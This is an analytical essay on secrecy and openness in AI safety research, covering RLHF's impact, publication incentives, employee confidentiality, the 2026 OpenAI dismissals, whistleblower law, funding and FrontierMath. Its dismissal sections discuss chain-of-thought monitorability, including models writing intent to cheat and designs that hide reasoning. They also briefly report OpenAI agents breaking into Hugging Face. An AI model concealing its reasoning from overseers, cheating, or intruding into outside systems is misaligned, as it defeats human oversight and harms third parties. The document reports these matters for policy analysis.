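Publishing a safety method also lets rival companies adopt it. A method that only one company knows can't prevent a catastrophe at another. *On closed-door AI safety research* considers the opposing argument that careless companies should be left to make their mistakes in public. When xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the embarrassment may have done more for regulation than a quiet fix would have. Companies that have to work out safety for themselves might also understand it better, and would have fewer people free to make models more powerful. But nobody can ensure that a careless company's failure will only be embarrassing. And in such a small field, having several teams secretly solve the same problem wastes scarce research effort. Repeating a study is useful when someone compares the results, which can't happen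 if neither team knows about the other.

### The case of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment method to become commercially important. In the usual version, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023).

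Christiano's main reason was that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails. Before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. Several more ambitious proposals also use the same components, including one in which AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge questions too hard to answer alone.

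The most serious objection was that RLHF had helped start a commercial race. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that to RLHF because it was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying models had also improved since GPT-3, and that the public hadn't noticed how good they were until OpenAI put one in an easy-to-use chat window. He argued that training on well-chosen examples of dialogue, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

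There was only weak evidence on how much difference RLHF made. OpenAI had released two similar models a few months apart, one trained on the answers that human reviewers rated highest and the other with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. But OpenAI might also have trained them on different data, and one commenter pointed out that average scores on tame questions don't show how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it say something appalling. Habryka thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, showed what happened without RLHF. Sydney was much more erratic than ChatGPT, and Habryka considered it commercially unviable. However, the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was another commenter's guess.

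When Habryka and Christiano put numbers on their disagreement, it was smaller than it had seemed. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion 2 to 5 per cent of it, and Christiano accepted this. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed highly capable AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards building such systems, and partly because Google and Microsoft were now racing each other.

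Those estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought another method would have worked nearly as well, so Christiano's figure for RLHF must be well under one to four weeks. Christiano estimated the effect of all of their own work on RLHF and early language models at perhaps a few days.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner makes a difference even if it is inevitable, and that the harm still has to be compared with the good. Both answers seem logically correct to me, but neither side made the estimate that this comparison requires, which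 is how much RLHF had improved safety.

Christiano conceded that the more ambitious methods RLHF was supposed to lead to needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have worked on other problems until someone else developed RLHF, and he found this the most compelling argument that the early work had achieved little.

The case is weaker evidence about publication than it might seem, because OpenAI both developed RLHF and used it in its own product. Had it kept every paper secret, it could still have released ChatGPT, and Google would still have seen how popular it was. Secrecy might have slowed competitors who wanted to copy the method, but to prevent the rest of the harm that Habryka described, OpenAI would have had to avoid doing the research or selling the result.

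### An illustrative model

A small calculation shows how a company and the public can disagree about the same paper. The numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that others would not soon find the result themselves, *V* its safety value to others, *K* the harm from capability spillover, and *F* the cost of publishing, mainly in researchers' time. Publishing is worthwhile if

*p*(*V* − *K*) > *F*.

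With *p* = 0.5, *V* = 10, *K* = 4 and *F* = 2, the left side is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is more than *F*, so the company should publish. But suppose the company counts only 60 per cent of the value to others, and would also lose an advantage over its competitors worth *R* = 3. *R* belongs inside the brackets because the company loses that advantage anyway if its competitors soon make the same discovery.

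| What the company counts | Calculation | Exceeds *F* = 2? |
|---|---|---|
| All of *V*, no loss to competitors | 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3 | Yes |
| 60 per cent of *V*, no loss to competitors | 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1 | No |
| All of *V*, and *R* = 3 | 0.5 × (10 − 4 − 3) = 1.5 | No |
| 60 per cent of *V*, and *R* = 3 | 0.5 × (6 − 4 − 3) = −0.5 | No |

Either change alone is enough to make the company withhold the result. So even a company that loses nothing to competitors may publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

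The remedies differ, though. In the second and third rows, the company would publish if *F* were low enough, and an informal outlet such as OpenAI's alignment blog lowers it. In the last row, the company expects to lose by publishing even if *F* is zero, so more blogs won't help.

The model also shows the flaw in the dilemma about RLHF. The "no difference" half is the case where *p* is low, which makes the whole left side small. When *p* is high the effect is large, but the critic still needed to show that *K* is greater than *V*, because otherwise the effect isn't harmful.

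Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of *p*. They accept that a publication matters less if attackers could work out the result on their own, but they don't think researchers should excuse a risky paper because another group will soon publish the same result. Suppose *V* = 4 and *K* = 10. At *p* = 0.1 the expected damage is only 0.6, which a researcher might well ignore for the sake of a publication. If every group that makes the discovery reasons the same way, one of them will publish and the world will suffer the full damage. Shevlane and Dafoe would have each group ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

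The same mistake can keep useful work private. With the original numbers and *p* = 0.3, the benefit of publishing is 1.8, slightly less than the downside. Several companies could each withhold a good safety result because they expect another to publish it.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats publication as a yes-or-no choice, but a company can release the idea without the code, or tell a few people now and everybody in six months. It uses one *p* for both benefit and harm, although people who would use a result for safety may be much slower to find it than those who would use it for capabilities. It also leaves out what the company gains when outsiders correct its mistakes, or when the freedom to publish attracts good researchers. Finally, it assumes that someone knows *V* and *K*. If most results do little and a few do enormous good or harm, an average is a poor guide. Since nobody can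 unpublish a paper, it may be worth waiting to learn more.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

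These results show a plain security reason for secrecy, though they aren't alignment results. Newer standards don't share the weaknesses, but moving to them is slow, and even these two companies expect to finish switching their own systems only in the first half of 2027. If they published the methods now, attackers could use them long before most organisations had changed their cryptography. This is much closer to the master keys than to an ordinary software flaw. The companies announced only that the weaknesses exist, which gave defenders a reason to hurry without helping attackers much.

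Anthropic had been much more open when less was at stake. In July it described its findings in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) and explained that they did not affect any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing was good because the world was already replacing its older cryptography, and public attempts to break the new candidates would give people confidence in the ones that survived (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company that wanted only to protect a commercial lead would have had reason to hide its methods in July too.

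If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third group could too, so secrecy may not protect anyone for long. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' statement argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument supports continuing to look for weaknesses and fixing them quickly. The companies did not use it as an excuse to publish, which Shevlane and Dafoe warned against.

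Withholding the methods makes the findings harder to check. Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify some attacks by running the code, while subtler ones need human experts. Even with a computer-checked proof, somebody has to check that the theorem matches the intended claim. Cryptographers can't do any of these checks without seeing the methods. Defenders don't need the details in this case, because they can switch to the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones, but a company that wants to use a rival's alignment method has to know what the method is.

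## What may company researchers tell outsiders?

Publication review covers papers and blog posts. Researchers also discuss ideas over lunch, at workshops and in private chats, and nobody approves those conversations in advance. They have to judge for themselves what they may say, and can be fired for getting it wrong. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The three disputed this, and wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

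### How companies limit what staff say

Staff at frontier companies have a duty to keep their employers' unpublished information confidential, including model designs and test results, and this duty usually continues after they leave. It doesn't cover opinions. A researcher who thinks their employer is reckless can say so to a friend at METR, but can't support the claim with an unpublished test result.

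Someone who signs a non-disparagement agreement promises not to criticise the company, even by repeating public facts, but can still discuss published research with anyone. Some of these agreements also forbid people to mention that they have signed one, so outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is content or has promised to keep quiet.

Equity makes these promises expensive to break or refuse. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which "vest", or become the employee's property, over several years. People who leave normally keep whatever has vested. If the company can cancel vested equity, it can still put pressure on them long after they leave.

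Dismissal is the broadest threat. In California, an employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal, so a researcher can lose their job over a conversation that broke no agreement. Former employees can't be dismissed, which helps explain why so much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from people who have left.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

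In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. It was not clear what either had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written rough ideas about the safety and security measures advanced AI would need, taken out anything he thought sensitive, and sent the document to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI later called this a leak. He said that when he asked what had been confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

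Aschenbrenner had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concluded in *OpenAI #8* that if this was true, it looked like retaliation against a whistleblower, and noted that nobody seemed to have denied it. OpenAI did deny it in July, when a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

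Researchers often ask one another for comments on drafts, and alignment researchers had done so on LessWrong for years. Aschenbrenner says he removed sensitive material before asking for comments on his document. But the company disagreed with him about what was sensitive, and he learned this only after he had shared it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which they could not mention to anyone. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity so he could criticise OpenAI in future. He told the New York Times that about $1.7 million was at stake, most of what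 he owned.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then began releasing former employees from the agreements. By August, according to CapEdge, Altman had announced that the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's shares, the provision could keep people quiet. To speak out, a departing employee with most of their savings in the company would have needed unusual confidence that OpenAI wouldn't enforce it.

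In July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that they had filed a complaint about the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements were illegal, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Federal rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report violations of securities law to the SEC. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that senators also wrote to the company, asking it to promise not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements and to remove anything else it could use to penalise staff who raised concerns.

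These reforms made criticism much safer for former employees, but changed little for a current employee deciding how much to tell a friend at another organisation, because current employees still had a duty of confidentiality and could still be dismissed.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements too. Answering questions on LessWrong in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely put such terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. According to McCandlish, Anthropic had decided that the terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since June. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

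McCandlish regretted that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had very explicitly barred him from mentioning it, though Anthropic had since released him from it.

People stood to lose much less under Anthropic's terms than under OpenAI's. But for years, the silence of former Anthropic employees was less reliable as a good sign because the company had partly paid for it.

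### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports, they wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation. They asked companies to make four commitments:

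1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
2. to give staff an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
3. to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

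The last commitment is the most demanding, because it would sometimes require a company to excuse a breach of confidentiality. The signatories justified it by arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were legal.

The letter covered only warnings, so a company could keep all four commitments and still forbid a researcher to ask a friend at another company whether a training method worked there.

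### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

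All three had also worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, the degree to which a model's written reasoning lets people see what it is doing. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can sometimes read that a model intends to cheat. A company could lose this visibility by designing a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it out.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an article by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times, traces the dispute to the summer, when people at several AI companies were discussing such designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni told the Journal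 that he removed company secrets from it before showing it to Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the Hugging Face records, and Korbak was in touch with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed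 them.

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

### What the three say they were told

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He told the Journal that the company spoke of a breach of trust involving "unsanctioned channels". In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes in full, Korbak said he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

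Balesni's account is similar. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean he had leaked its intellectual property. He called the stated reasons a pretext. Later he seemed less sure. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it had been "just a badly executed investigation", mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

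Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, though she had asked it to nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong.

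On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its public promise to embed third-party assessors, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models.
- It should continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

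The fired researchers also asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

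### What OpenAI says, and what it hasn't disclosed

OpenAI has consistently said that it fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, mentions a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. The company's research leaders wrote that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They supported the letter's call for monitorable models and said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors.

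OpenAI gave journalists a little more detail. It told Fortune that it had found a "pattern of misconduct", and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It told NPR that each of the three had violated policy more than once. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

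In these statements OpenAI did not specify:

- what information each of the three mishandled, or who received it
- which rules they broke
- whether it had found the source of the leak to The Information
- what the further breach of trust was, or whether it had told the three about it.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. METR and Redwood told the Journal that they take confidentiality seriously. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

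On the public evidence, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the three broke a serious rule, a minor rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome, or no rule at all. The dismissals look suspicious because all three were prominent advocates of a safety measure that might restrict OpenAI's most valuable designs, and OpenAI dismissed them together without, they say, putting anything in writing. But they can't know everything the investigators found, and the deleted messages that might have cleared them might also have incriminated them. Employers often have legal reasons for saying little about a dismissal, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI had another reason, because Aschenbrenner said the company had told him exactly why it dismissed him, and the explanation made OpenAI look worse.

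### Are researchers now afraid to talk?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid permitted speech because they are unsure what will be punished. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for emailing a model's source code to a competitor, other employees would know what to avoid. But if they know only that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to METR and Redwood, the safest choice is not to talk to either organization.

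Researchers who speak candidly to outsiders also bear all of the risk to their pay, while other people get most of the benefit. Anthropic's personnel costs were over $322,000 per employee in a single quarter, or about $1.3 million a year. If a researcher at a company with similar costs thinks that speaking candidly carries a 1 per cent chance of losing a year's pay, the expected loss is roughly $13,000. The deterrent is weaker than this for a famous researcher who could find another job within a week, and may be stronger for someone whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

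The direct evidence of fear comes mainly from the three. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, warned staff at every lab that their employers could dismiss them at any moment. These accounts come from people who have left, and the three have an obvious interest in how the public sees their dismissal. But employees who are too frightened to speak are unlikely to give a newspaper their names. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the matter, which could reflect fear or ordinary discretion about colleagues who had just lost their jobs.

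There is also plenty of evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. While he worked there, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang and 1,385 other people signed a petition asking the US government to slow the development of frontier AI. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier company employees. If OpenAI had wanted to punish open criticism, it could have chosen many other people, and it had left these three alone for months.

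All of that happened before the dismissals, so it can't show how people behaved afterwards. It is also evidence about opinions, and Balesni's estimate of the odds of extinction revealed nothing about how OpenAI builds its models. The dispute was over information and private contacts, and staff could keep criticising their employers loudly while telling outside researchers less about their work.

Monitorability is especially difficult to discuss with outsiders because researchers can't discuss whether a new design hides a model's reasoning without discussing the design, which is among the things companies guard most closely. Like OpenAI, Anthropic restricts this information. In October it agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's and told its own staff to share information with them, but it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

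The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but so far this has not happened. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. It allows staff to speak to these assessors, though the assessors may not be able to pass on what they hear. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms protect OpenAI against published rumours, but an employee whose account Apollo can't check has to rely on the company to confirm it. Wang worries that employees won't tell the assessors what is going on at all.

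Reporting problems internally doesn't always get information to the people who need it. The House Democrats wrote in their October letter that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly. OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it replied in August to an earlier letter from Congress.

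An anonymous survey could show whether researchers have become more guarded if it covered how often they discuss unpublished work with people elsewhere and what they avoid discussing. It would also need to include companies that had not dismissed anyone. Otherwise, it would be hard to separate the effect of the dismissals from that of the summer's security incidents, which gave every company a reason to tighten its rules.

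### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the most relevant law. It requires certain frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, as Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) explains. It also gives whistleblowers limited protection.

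The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law's requirements, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These employees can tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The company may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

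This partly answers the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter, because it covers some dangers that are not illegal. But the list of people an employee can tell does not include journalists, METR, Redwood or researchers at rival companies. An engineer outside the safety teams who notices a danger may not qualify as a covered employee either, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to their superiors.

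Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new training method makes a model's reasoning unreadable, and has good grounds to think this creates a specific danger of catastrophe. SB 53 protects them if they tell the attorney general, but not if they describe the method to a friend at Redwood to find out whether anyone there has seen the same thing. They would also have no protection if they merely found the effect interesting, and most research conversations begin with that kind of interest.

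Korbak said that for months he had raised concerns within OpenAI about monitoring. SB 53 can protect internal reports, so a court might have to decide whether his concerns were specific enough and whether he was dismissed because of them. It would be harder to argue that the law protected his conversations with METR, even though having them was his job.

Legislators are unlikely to protect every technical conversation, because such a law would let employees give trade secrets to competitors. So whether a researcher can safely discuss their work with an outsider depends mostly on their employer's rules. Conjecture argued in 2022 that two groups can talk more freely when both have a written agreement on what they may repeat. The three researchers asked OpenAI for similar written terms when they left.

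## How do company money and model access affect outside researchers?

A frontier company can affect outside researchers' work even though it can't fire them. It may help fund some subjects and not others, decide who gets to test its models, and set the terms on which outsiders see confidential information. Many outside researchers may also want to work for it one day.

### Who pays for research outside the companies?

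The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for applicants from mid-2026, gives these estimates for the main funders of AI safety:

| Funder | Main source of money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
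| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Not given | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

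Many of these figures are guesses from public information. Funders sometimes give to one another, so some of the money may appear twice, and it pays for policy work and training as well as alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is especially rough. It had announced $130 million in grants so far and planned to give $1 billion to all its causes. For technical work alone, MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts Coefficient's grants at more than $150 million in 2025. (MATS trains new safety researchers.)

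Coefficient provided nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total from all the funders in the bulletin, including the smaller ones, and would provide a little over half of the 2026 total.

Governments pay for less of this work. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have had limited interest in alignment research. Even the National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme was a partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

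### Money from the companies and their owners

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in "Superalignment Fast Grants", in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The program offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 to graduate students. Five months later OpenAI dissolved the team that the grants were named after.

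More recently, OpenAI has helped fund the Alignment Project, which is run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about a fifth. More than 800 applicants applied in the first round, and the institute shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed their full proposals, and 60 received grants of up to £1 million.

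OpenAI said its contribution would increase the number of projects but not influence which ones were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, explained the contribution in a statement that Computer Weekly printed: "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The list of winners is consistent with that, as it includes LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. OpenAI and Anthropic make much of their money from agents, so a sponsor trying to steer grants towards its own products would probably not have chosen LawZero, although it is only one of 60 winners.

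Much larger sums may come from the companies' shareholders. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be more than Coefficient is expected to give in 2026. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock.

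Little of this money has reached alignment researchers yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are also hoping for the money, and at least one founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children.

Coefficient's money is also connected to Anthropic, because Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so they would not profit personally. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

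### Do donors influence what people study?

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who look for the most effective ways to do good), argues that Anthropic's new wealth will favour research that suits Anthropic. Donors would support safety tests that the company can use in its own policies, or alignment research that improves its products. They would give little to groups such as PauseAI, whose work implies that Anthropic should stop. Nobody would have to give orders or make threats, because thousands of separate donations would have the same effect.

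This prediction is about money that people mostly haven't given yet, and it assumes that Anthropic's employees will want similar things, which they may not. If Jasmine Wang's guess was right, nearly a tenth of frontier company staff signed a petition asking the government to slow AI down.

Anthropic's employees might also prefer research that suits Anthropic simply because of what they believe. People who think it is better to build advanced AI carefully than to stop are more likely to take a job there, and they would probably donate the same way if they had no shares. Checking whether donors' choices change after they sell their stock could help separate belief from financial interest.

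Researchers who want AI development restricted can apply for funding elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits on AI, off-switches and committees that can veto projects. But the fund's expected $30 million for 2026 is less than 2 per cent of the total in the bulletin.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over company money is about FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished math problems. The research group Epoch AI commissioned them from more than 60 mathematicians to measure AI capabilities. FrontierMath doesn't test alignment, but some contributors probably hoped it would give the world warning of dangerous progress.

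Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2 per cent of it. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which scored just over 25 per cent, as Fortune (2025) reports. In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

In the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch contractor writing as Meemi complained that many of the mathematicians working on the test didn't know OpenAI was paying. Epoch had asked them to sign nondisclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them into online editors, in case they leaked. Meemi thought most people had assumed that only Epoch would ever run the test. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

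OpenAI did have most of the FrontierMath problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the data until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was involved, and hadn't named the company. Besiroglu thought Epoch should have refused to sign without the right to tell its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

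Epoch AI later gave more detail in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had asked to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but received permission only shortly before o3 came out.

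Epoch bears more blame in this account than in its apology. Epoch acknowledged that the contract had not stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was paying for the work, without naming the company. OpenAI was responsible for keeping its name secret, but Epoch could have given the mathematicians enough information to ask questions or turn down the job.

It was also unclear whether anyone could check OpenAI's score. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had no access to a separate set of problems, which Epoch could use for independent tests, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing that set. Glazer believed OpenAI's result was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet. In the final arrangement, OpenAI would see the questions in a set of 50 problems but not the solutions.

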